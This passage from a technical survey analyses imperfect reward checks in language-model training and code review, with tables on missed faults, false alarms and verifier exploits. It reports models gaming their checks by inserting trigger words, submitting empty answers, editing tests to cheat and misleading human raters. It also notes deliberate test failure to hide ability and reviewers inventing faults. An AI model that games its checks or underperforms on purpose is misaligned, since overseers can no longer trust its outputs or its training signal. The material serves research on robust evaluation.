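Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the prediction by flipping test verdicts at random while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. The results are averages over five runs:

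| Missed-fault rate | False-alarm rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward than correct ones on average, and training destroyed the model's ability. When J is positive, Rad and colleagues predict that random errors only slow learning and leave the final accuracy unchanged. Their runs ended after 1,410 updates, with accuracy still lower at lower values of J, so they do not test the prediction about final accuracy. That prediction also depends on the training method. Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and according to the same analysis, final accuracy then depends on J however long training lasts.

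### Which error does more harm at the same J

At a J of 0.3, the model did slightly better with only false alarms than with only missed faults. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, made a similar comparison on sums of three to six decimal numbers, and their two models disagreed about which error was worse:

| Model and task | Error rate | Only false alarms | Only missed faults | No errors |
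|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 70% | 16.0% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 50% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 50% | 80.0% | 87.4% | 93.5% |

Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of this. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 12.8% of answers are correct and J is 0.3, a check with only false alarms passes about 4% of answers, and this gap is 1.56. A check with only missed faults passes about 74%, and the gap is 0.68. These values assume large groups. For groups of eight, which Rad and colleagues used, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60. They are closer together because nearly three-quarters of these groups contain no passing answer when the check has only false alarms.

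The order reverses once more than half of the answers are correct. Most answers in the Python experiment stayed wrong throughout, so the check with only false alarms had the stronger signal. The arithmetic models started at around 20% correct and rose above 80%, so each check had the stronger signal for part of the run. Rad and colleagues instead link their result to a formula for late training, but that formula gives the opposite order. In it, the share of wrong answers shrinks with the square of training time when there are no false alarms, and only in proportion to time when there are some.

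A third study can't settle the question. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the two error rates while training models on MBPP, the set of short Python exercises. For each group of answers, they made one random decision about whether to flip all the passes and another about whether to flip all the failures. If only one of the two flips happens, every answer gets the same reward and the group teaches nothing. If both happen, every advantage reverses. With error rates a and b, the average signal is therefore

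(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab = 1 − a − b = J

Swapping a and b does not change this average or the probability of each outcome, so the experiment could not have shown a difference between the two errors. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as the source of the advice to avoid missed faults first, but Plesner and colleagues state that they did not establish any general preference.

### What J leaves out even when errors are random

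Plesner and colleagues also found that random errors with the same rates can have different effects. They trained Qwen3 8B with a 10% chance of error in the check's verdicts and measured its average test score on 90 held-out problems. The final score was 0.884 without errors, 0.883 when they flipped the verdicts for whole groups of answers together, and 0.863 when they flipped verdicts one at a time. Flipping a whole group reverses its advantages but keeps the contrast between its answers, and most other groups still train the model in the right direction. Individual flips scramble the order of answers within a group. Each setting had two to six runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

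The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

Models can even appear to learn when J is zero. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of each. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the check was good, particularly on a benchmark older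 than the model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random error gives the model nothing to learn, because no change in its answers makes the error more likely. An exploitable error depends on something the model can produce, such as a word or a format. Egashira and colleagues planted errors of both kinds in a check for their arithmetic task, so they always knew the true answer. Accuracy on 500 new questions after training was:

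| Error in the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The false alarms did little harm here because the models learned to use another format. Even a check that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. False alarms are harder to avoid when the check rejects every correct answer to a whole class of tasks, because changing the format then doesn't get a correct answer accepted.

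Accepting nearly correct answers stopped progress early. By about the fiftieth update, the check was accepting almost every wrong answer the model wrote. Nearly all groups then contained only passes, so their advantages were zero.

The two keywords had different effects because they came with different ways of answering. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it before ordinary working, while models that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and then made up its output. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a way of answering that was almost always wrong.

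Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated from true correctness, of answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase the check rewards | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
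|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with good answers spread and stopped progress early. Those associated with bad answers either became widespread or disappeared, depending largely on how common they were at the start. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

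An evaluator who measured J before training would have rated that check highly. The phrase appeared in 12.8% of the first answers, so the missed-fault rate was about 13–15%. The check raised no false alarms, so J was at least 0.85, yet training left the model at 2%. In the Python experiment, a random check with a J of only 0.3 improved the model. Once every answer contains the phrase, the check misses every fault and J is zero.

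A check with a lower initial error rate can still lead to a worse training result. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. But training with the one-sided check ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed answers consistently too high or too low.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

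Egashira and colleagues then made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but did not collapse completely. When it worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a perfect check.

The reward comparison from the incentive argument suggests a reason. A wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time gets an average reward of 0.5, so it beats answering honestly only while fewer than half of honest answers are correct. The models exceed 50% accuracy during normal training. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 updates, which fits this explanation. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. But that measure uses true correctness, so it does not depend on how often the check rewards the trigger.

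Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model, and a check that is safe for one model can be ruinous for another. A version of Qwen that its developers had already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it.

These experiments used a simple task and deliberate errors. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but Egashira and colleagues note that real checks may have several faults that interact.

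### Judges and test suites in real training

Accidental errors can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi report one training run with a model judge in which 94% of the outputs became the same stock phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

A judge's accuracy before training does not reliably predict how well it will work when a model is trained against it. One scoring model withstood a direct technical attack but still failed in training. Another checker was far more accurate than a rule-based one on a fixed set of answers, but improved the trained model by only 0.8 percentage points.

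Plesner and colleagues compared training with two judges that predicted test results for their Python tasks. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score on the real tests was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when trained with those tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score on the real tests peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, so a low false-alarm rate was not enough to prevent this decline. They did only one training run per judge, and the result does not show how the model gained the smaller judge's approval.

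Test suites can have gaps that a model never learns to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak MBPP tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 updates.

The danger is greater when the model can alter the tests or the program that runs them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers also started six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models began to cheat within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. In a separate study, a model's first attempts to cheat failed and it went back to honest work, but later attempts succeeded. An evaluator who stopped measuring during the honest period would have missed the later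 cheating.

### Checks with reliable rejections

Many checks are much more trustworthy when they reject an output than when they accept it. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call such checks one-sided. Test suites are an example, as long as the tests themselves are right. Before any reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues measured several checks on outputs from Qwen3-4B:

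| Task and check | Rejected outputs that are wrong | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Missed-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming), public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 12.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 10.8% |
| CodeContests (programming), public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), rules on form and content | 100% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
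| OlympiadBench (mathematics), the model checks its own work | 95.8% | 46.3% | 87.5% |

J can be high even when most accepted programs are wrong. In the TACO figures, the tests reject no correct programs and catch 88% of wrong ones, so J is 0.88. But only about 6% of all programs were correct, so nearly two-thirds of the accepted programs are wrong.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to learn from rejections alone. Their method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards an answer for passing. The penalty weakens once an answer is already less likely than it was under a fixed copy of the model. The method also scales the penalty by the share of the group that passed. If two of eight answers pass, the six that failed receive a quarter of the full penalty. If none passes, the method applies no penalty, because there is no sign that the model has a better answer to move towards.

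Cai and colleagues' work supports the idea for random errors. One of their corrections weights each answer using only the false-alarm rate e, with a weight of e after a pass and e − 1 after a rejection. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so on average training makes wrong answers less likely and leaves correct ones alone. With no false alarms, the weights are 0 and −1, so the model learns only from rejections. The developer doesn't need to know the missed-fault rate, which is usually harder to measure.

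Xu and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 answers was correct, averaged over the five benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Rejections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 52.1% |

The gain was not universal, since GRPO did slightly better on OlympiadBench with the larger model. The measure also rises with variety among the 16 answers, so it does not show whether fakes make up a smaller share of the outputs that pass.

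This method can still make fakes that pass the check more likely, because making rejected answers less likely makes all other answers more likely. If all the model's answers become fakes that pass, there are no rejections left to learn from, and the method cannot correct the model.

### Human raters

Human reviewers are also a check that a model can learn to pass. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined this in question answering and programming. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are expected to approve. The study concludes that models learned from this imperfect reward to exploit reviewers' weaknesses and to persuade them even when an output was wrong.

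A comparison with a better reward supports this conclusion. The researchers trained models to give correct answers, or to write programs that passed all of the benchmark's unit tests. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, training had rewarded only the answer, so the explanations were often unconvincing and raters chose "unsure". A change in approval therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model is getting better or more misleading.

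Researchers have since found similar effects with model judges. Gupta and Joshi trained a model on medical questions, using a weak judge to mark its answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that the judge newly counted as met, the share that were actually unmet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another study, the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and the trained model's outputs also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality. Labels for measuring a trained model therefore need occasional checks against something other than a judge's opinion, such as the result of running the code.

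### Measuring again on the trained model's outputs

A test on saved outputs cannot detect a change in what the model writes. Suppose a check accepts 2% of wrong outputs at random and also accepts every output with a particular feature. At first, 1% of wrong outputs have the feature. After training, 60% do. If half of all outputs are correct at both times, the results are:

| | Before training | After training |
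|---|---|---|
| Missed-fault rate on saved outputs | 3% | 3% |
| Missed-fault rate on current outputs | 3% | 61% |
| Passing outputs that are wrong | 3% | 38% |

Egashira and colleagues observed this kind of rise directly, with planted errors. For ordinary checks that compare answers with a trusted reference or test suite, Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis that few researchers have tested. They recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with a measure of true performance that is not used in the reward.

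The missed-fault rate can rise even if the model has not exploited the check, because the rate also tends to rise as models improve. Suppose a check catches 90 faults and misses 10 per 1,000 outputs. If training removes half of the caught faults and none of the missed ones, the rate rises from 10% to 18%, but the check still misses 10 faults per 1,000 outputs. An increase in the number of missed faults per 1,000 outputs is stronger evidence that training is producing faulty outputs that pass the check.

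On its own, the missed-fault rate can also make training look like a failure when it has reduced the number of wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues sometimes replaced the faulty check with a perfect one during training. Using the perfect check for one update in ten was enough to turn most early plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it for every second update. In most cases the models kept using the trigger, so the faulty check still accepted nearly every wrong answer. But they had learned to combine the trigger with correct working, so fewer of their answers were wrong.

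A developer can look for exploitable errors as follows:

1. Save a random sample of outputs before, during and after training, and label them with a method that plays no part in the reward.
2. Count missed faults and false alarms separately in each sample, and record the number of fakes per 1,000 outputs.
3. Sort the missed faults by what they have in common, such as a phrase, a format or an edited test file, and see which groups grow.
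4. Run the check several times on the same fakes. A model has more to gain from a fake that always passes than from one that passes occasionally.
5. After repairing the check, search for new weaknesses as well as retesting the old ones.

The last step matters because repairs tend to work only on the weaknesses they target. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose developers retrained it on phrases known to fool it. The average number of missed faults in training fell from 655 to 42, but a fresh search found phrases that still made the judge accept about 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

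Successful training makes the missed-fault rate harder to measure. If 95% of outputs are correct, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 wrong ones. If the check accepts 10 of those, the true missed-fault rate could be from about 10% to 34%. The developer therefore needs a larger sample as the model improves, or the estimate will become less certain while the remaining faults become harder to see.

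## Recognising when false alarms matter as much or more

A check with a low false-alarm rate can still produce more false alarms than missed faults. Suppose that after training, 950 outputs are correct and 50 are wrong, and the check accepts 10 of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the correct ones. That makes 10 missed faults and 19 false alarms, so the missed faults do more harm in total only if each one is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a false alarm. Several common conditions increase the number of false alarms or the harm each one does, and evaluators can look for signs of most of them.

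### Benchmarks with tests that are too strict

Tests taken from real software projects often reject correct code, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks in the audit mentioned earlier. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description left open, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not include. Another 5.1% had various other problems.

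In one task from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the description covers only one of the three issues that the developers' change fixed, but the tests cover all three.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could pass none of them fairly, its highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Strict tests also favour models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

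The audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. It was therefore unlikely to find many tests that were too lenient, because lenient tests make a task easier to pass. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed and concluded that many of the tests were too lenient. The same benchmark therefore has both kinds of error, and each audit examined cases where one kind was more likely to appear.

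OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in about 15% of the tasks the agents judged broken and about 28% of those the engineers judged broken (4.1% and 9.4% of all tasks). Most of the other broken tasks had strict tests or unclear descriptions that could make correct work fail.

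Strict tests need repair however much more weight missed faults are given, but a metric that counts only missed faults would not reveal the problem. Repairs also have to address both false alarms and missed faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its model rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

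### Test suites written by models

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured strictness directly by running model-written tests on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions, labelled using the extended HumanEval tests. Each model wrote one test suite per HumanEval task from the task's description.

Most suites rejected most of the correct solutions. The researchers then kept only those suites that accepted the task's reference solution:

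| Model that wrote the tests | Correct solutions rejected, all suites | Correct solutions rejected, kept suites | Suites kept | Wrong solutions caught by kept suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 4% | 35% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71% | 3% | 27% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 1% | 39% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0% | 13% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 0% | 5% | 54% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range for all suites as 58–92%, which leaves out Mistral-7B.)

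The unfiltered suites by Qwen2.5-72B missed 3.4% of wrong solutions, compared with 8.1% for the suites that the researchers kept, but they also rejected 57.8% of correct solutions instead of 1.4%. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the unfiltered suites would be better overall only if missing a wrong solution were more than 12 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The comparison is rough, because the kept suites cover only 39% of the tasks, and those may be the easier ones.

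The usual mistake was a wrong expected value. In a separate test of the 14-billion-parameter model, 115 of 164 suites ran properly but failed because the model had miscalculated what the program should return. For example, a test of `add` might use the revealing inputs 1 and 2 but expect 4. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong values with the reference solution's actual output, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught 95% of wrong solutions, so the model had chosen useful inputs.

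Both remedies need a solution known to be correct, which a developer may not have for a new task. The main experiments also used models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Allowing reasoning narrowed the gap between judging code and writing tests for an Opus model but did not help GPT-5.1.

### Reviewers that explain and repair

A model reviewer may become too strict because of how the prompt is worded. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their descriptions, without running any tests. Each task had one correct and one buggy program. One prompt asked only for a verdict. A longer prompt also asked the model to explain a rejection and fix the code. On HumanEval the error rates were:

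| Model | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation and fix | Missed faults, verdict only | Missed faults, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

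Asking for an explanation without a fix more than doubled GPT-4o's false alarm rate, to 58.5%, but slightly reduced the rates for Gemini and Mistral. Mistral also missed about twice as many faults.

On MBPP, the longer prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 missed faults and raised its false alarms from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra fault caught, in a sample where half the programs were buggy. If only 10% were buggy and the error rates stayed the same, there would be more than 120 extra false alarms per fault caught. In either case, the longer prompt is justified only if missing a fault does more harm than that many false alarms. Jin and Chen accept that a strict prompt may still be right where nobody can tolerate a faulty program, so their result does not rule out weighting missed faults more heavily than false alarms.

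The models' reasons for rejecting correct code weaken another part of the argument. Nearly half of 4,190 such explanations cited a logic error, often without an input that would reveal it, and another 14% relied on an invented requirement. These false alarms don't push programmers towards code that is correct and also looks correct, because there is no real error to fix. A practical safeguard is to ask the reviewer for an input on which the program fails, and then run the program on it.

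A model's strictness can also vary. In the study by Moon and colleagues, GPT-4o missed faults more often than it raised false alarms, whereas here it did the opposite. Developers therefore need to measure both error rates with the prompt and kind of code they will use.

### Why a count of defects can mislead

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents ReviveBench, a benchmark in which coding agents restore broken software or rebuild engineering programs from specifications. The researchers recorded 28 defects in their own checks, of which 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and 2 caused them to accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

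The log doesn't show how often each error occurred or how much harm it did. When a strong model fails, someone may look for a mistake in the check, but people rarely do so when a model passes. Defects that let wrong work pass are therefore more likely to remain hidden.

One of the two that did come to light was serious. In a fluid-simulation task, the program was supposed to calculate a flow and report a measure of its own error. After the researchers renamed one output of a 134-line program that contained no simulation, the check gave it full marks. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and always reported an error of zero. Because of this, the researchers withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper. They also say that one reason to treat the two errors differently is that missed faults limit how much resampling can help.

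Two of their methods can help to find thresholds and reference answers that are wrong:

- Solve each task by the method that the specification prescribes, and see whether the result passes. This exposed four thresholds that the prescribed methods did not meet.
- Compare the failing answers of different models. Three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference, which had used a scale factor that the specification never defined.

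Agreement among models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the check is wrong. In another case, four models agreed with one another against the reference, and the reference was right.

### False alarms on hard problems

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate on problems where correct outputs are scarce. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning without seeing the reference answers. They ranked the problems by how often the models solved them and divided them into four equal groups. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges' ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

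The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. This method fails when the judge's own solution is wrong, and Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. Replacing the judge with a more capable model may not help much. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which judges accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65%.

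A calculation shows how the average hides the problem. Suppose that a producer answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 5% right, and answers 1,000 easy ones and gets 95% right. With the two false-alarm rates above:

| | Correct answers | Correct answers rejected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 24.5 | 49.0% |
| Easy | 950 | 5.7 | 0.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 30.2 | 3.0% |

Reporting only the 3.0% would make the judge look lenient, although it rejects half of the correct answers to hard questions. This matters in training because a model needs examples of success to learn a hard task. If 5% of the model's answers are correct, about 34% of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. If the judge rejects 49% of correct answers, only about 19% of groups contain a correct answer that earns a reward.

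Hard questions also produce more wrong answers for the judge to miss. In the example, 950 of the 1,000 hard answers are wrong, and a judge that accepts 10% of those lets 95 through. False alarms then do more harm in total only if losing a correct answer is nearly four times as bad as accepting a wrong one. That could be true in a search for a proof, where a later step will expose a wrong candidate but nothing can recover a correct one that was discarded. It is unlikely to be true of code that goes straight into a product.

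The same experiments also suggest that missed faults deserve closer attention as producers improve. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers, its missed-fault rate was 32% for answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. A developer may therefore need to reduce both false alarms on hard problems and missed faults in strong models' answers. None of the problems involved code, so the figures may not carry over to code review.

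### Rare faults and alarms that nobody reads

At a base rate of 1%, the detector from the earlier precision example, which catches 80% of faults and flags 10% of correct outputs, raises 107 alarms per 1,000 outputs, and only 8 of them are real. Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change to the detector | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Catches every fault | 9% |
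| Raises half as many false alarms | 14% |
| Flags 0.8% of correct outputs instead of 10% | 50% |

Even if the detector caught every faulty output, more than 90% of its alarms would still be false. The typical alarm would be worth reading only if false alarms fell sharply.

People may stop reading alarms that are nearly always false, and then they miss the real faults among them. A second detector that catches only half of the faults but flags 0.5% of correct outputs would raise about 10 alarms per 1,000 outputs, 5 of them real. If engineers read all of these but fewer than five-eighths of the first detector's 107 alarms, they would find more faults with the second detector.

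OpenAI tuned its code reviewer with this risk in mind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that people bypass defences that are slow or noisy. They therefore accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs in return for more reliable comments. They want the comments to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

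where P(correct) is the probability that the comment identifies a real problem. Suppose that finding a bug saves five hours, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment is then worth showing if its chance of being right is above 9.4%. The first detector's average alarm does not reach this level, and the second's easily does.

If checking took no time, the formula would reduce to the earlier threshold rule. The cost ratio would be 300 minutes to 20, or 15, and the comment would need only a 6.25% chance of being right. Checking raises the required chance because someone has to read the correct comments too.

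Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that they read many of the comments, but a code change does not prove that the comment was right. Trębacz and colleagues also don't report how often developers would bypass a noisier reviewer, so the size of the benefit from higher precision is unknown.

A false alarm can do more damage if the developer believes it. In a discussion of Sashiko, an AI tool for reviewing software patches, one commenter said that a convincing false alarm might lead a developer to add a bug. If about one in twelve of its false alarms did so, the first detector above would introduce as many faults as it found. Paf (2026), a user of the tool, considered the worry overblown in *False positive identification rate* and had not yet seen the tool wrongly report that a fix was definitely needed, although its less certain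 comments were of lower quality. These are opinions from individual users, and nobody in the exchange had measured how often a false alarm leads to a bug.

A defender of the asymmetry can try to reduce false alarms without giving up detection. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. Another option is to run an automatic second check on flagged outputs only. If this check dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real alarms, engineers would see about 12 alarms instead of 107, and about 7 of them would be real. Both changes take computing time, but neither requires engineers to read more alarms.

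Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priority for checks used in training, where they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept over-sensitive checks. No person has to read the alarms, and the checks can use extra information about the task. But random false alarms still reduce J as much as missed faults do. They also warn that a model trained too hard against such a check may produce overly cautious or stylised code. They report no experiment comparing the two priorities in training.

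### Discarding the only good output

A false alarm does the most damage when a task has only one correct candidate. In automated program repair, for example, a tool may generate many patches that pass a project's tests, of which only one fixes the bug. If a detector discards that patch, no later reviewer can choose it.

An engineer can instead use the detector to rank the patches. Suppose 20 patches pass the tests and one is correct. The detector flags 90% of wrong patches and 20% of correct ones. The engineer reads patches until reaching the correct one, which they recognise.

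| Use of the detector | Patches read per bug, on average | Bugs with no fix |
|---|---|---|
| None, patches in random order | 10.5 | 0% |
| Discard flagged patches | 1.9 | 20% |
| Put flagged patches last | 3.9 | 0% |

Discarding flagged patches saves reading about two patches per bug, but loses one fix in five. Recovering each lost fix would have meant reading about 9.6 more patches, so discarding is worthwhile only if a fix is worth less than that reading. In this case, a false alarm can lose the entire fix, while a missed fault only adds reading time.

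Gupta and Joshi report similar evidence from a training method that uses a model's most common answer as the label. Using a tool-based verifier's verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote improved results on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though the verifier's precision was only 25–39%. Using the same verifier to filter out answers made results worse.

Ranking works only if someone can recognise the correct output later. If the tool installs the top-ranked patch automatically, no engineer checks it first, and a wrong patch may be worse than none. When a competent reviewer checks the patches that pass the filter, the most useful measure is the share of tasks that still have at least one correct candidate. The share of accepted patches that are wrong matters more when no one checks them.

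### Faults that are cheap to reverse

Some faults do little harm because people notice them quickly and can undo them completely. If a broken internal script takes ten minutes to restore and a false alarm takes half an hour to resolve, missing the fault wastes only a third as much time as the false alarm, so the accept-or-reject rule accepts any output with less than a 75% chance of being wrong. A strict detector would waste more time on false alarms than it saved by preventing faults.

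A correct review comment can be worth making in one project and not in another. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out. They let developers adjust the balance between false alarms and missed faults with written instructions for each project.

An average based on ordinary faults can be misleading if a few faults are irreversible. Suppose 99% of missed faults waste 12 minutes each, but 1% destroy data and waste 100 hours each. The average is then about 1.2 hours. If a false alarm wastes half an hour, a missed fault wastes 2.4 times as much time on average, compared with 0.4 times for ordinary faults alone. Faulty outputs that look correct may also take longer to notice, because they pass the tests that would normally reveal a problem. Evaluators should therefore base the estimate on faults that got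 through the check, and make separate estimates for changes that affect areas such as stored data or payments.

### Choosing the metric for the condition

The asymmetry can also emphasise the wrong outputs if a producer gains by looking worse than it is. A producer might fail a test on purpose to hide an ability, for example, and the outputs that need investigation would then be among the failures.

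| Condition | Symptom | Change to the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are too strict | Known-correct solutions fail, or different models fail in the same way | Run the tests on varied correct solutions and report both error rates |
| A reviewer invents faults | Objections come without an input on which the program fails | Measure both error rates with the exact prompt, and check each claimed failure by running the code |
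| False alarms fall on hard problems | The average rate is low, but few correct answers to hard tasks pass | Report both error rates by difficulty |
| Faults are rare and people read the alarms | Most alarms are false, or engineers stop opening them | Report precision at the expected base rate, and real faults found per hour of reading |
| Correct candidates are scarce | Tasks that had a correct output before filtering have none afterwards | Report the share of tasks that keep at least one correct output |
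| Faults are cheap to reverse | Repairs are quick and leave no lasting damage | Lower the cost ratio, with a separate ratio for irreversible faults |
| The producer gains by failing | The producer does better on similar work when a low score brings no benefit | Audit failing outputs as well as passing ones |
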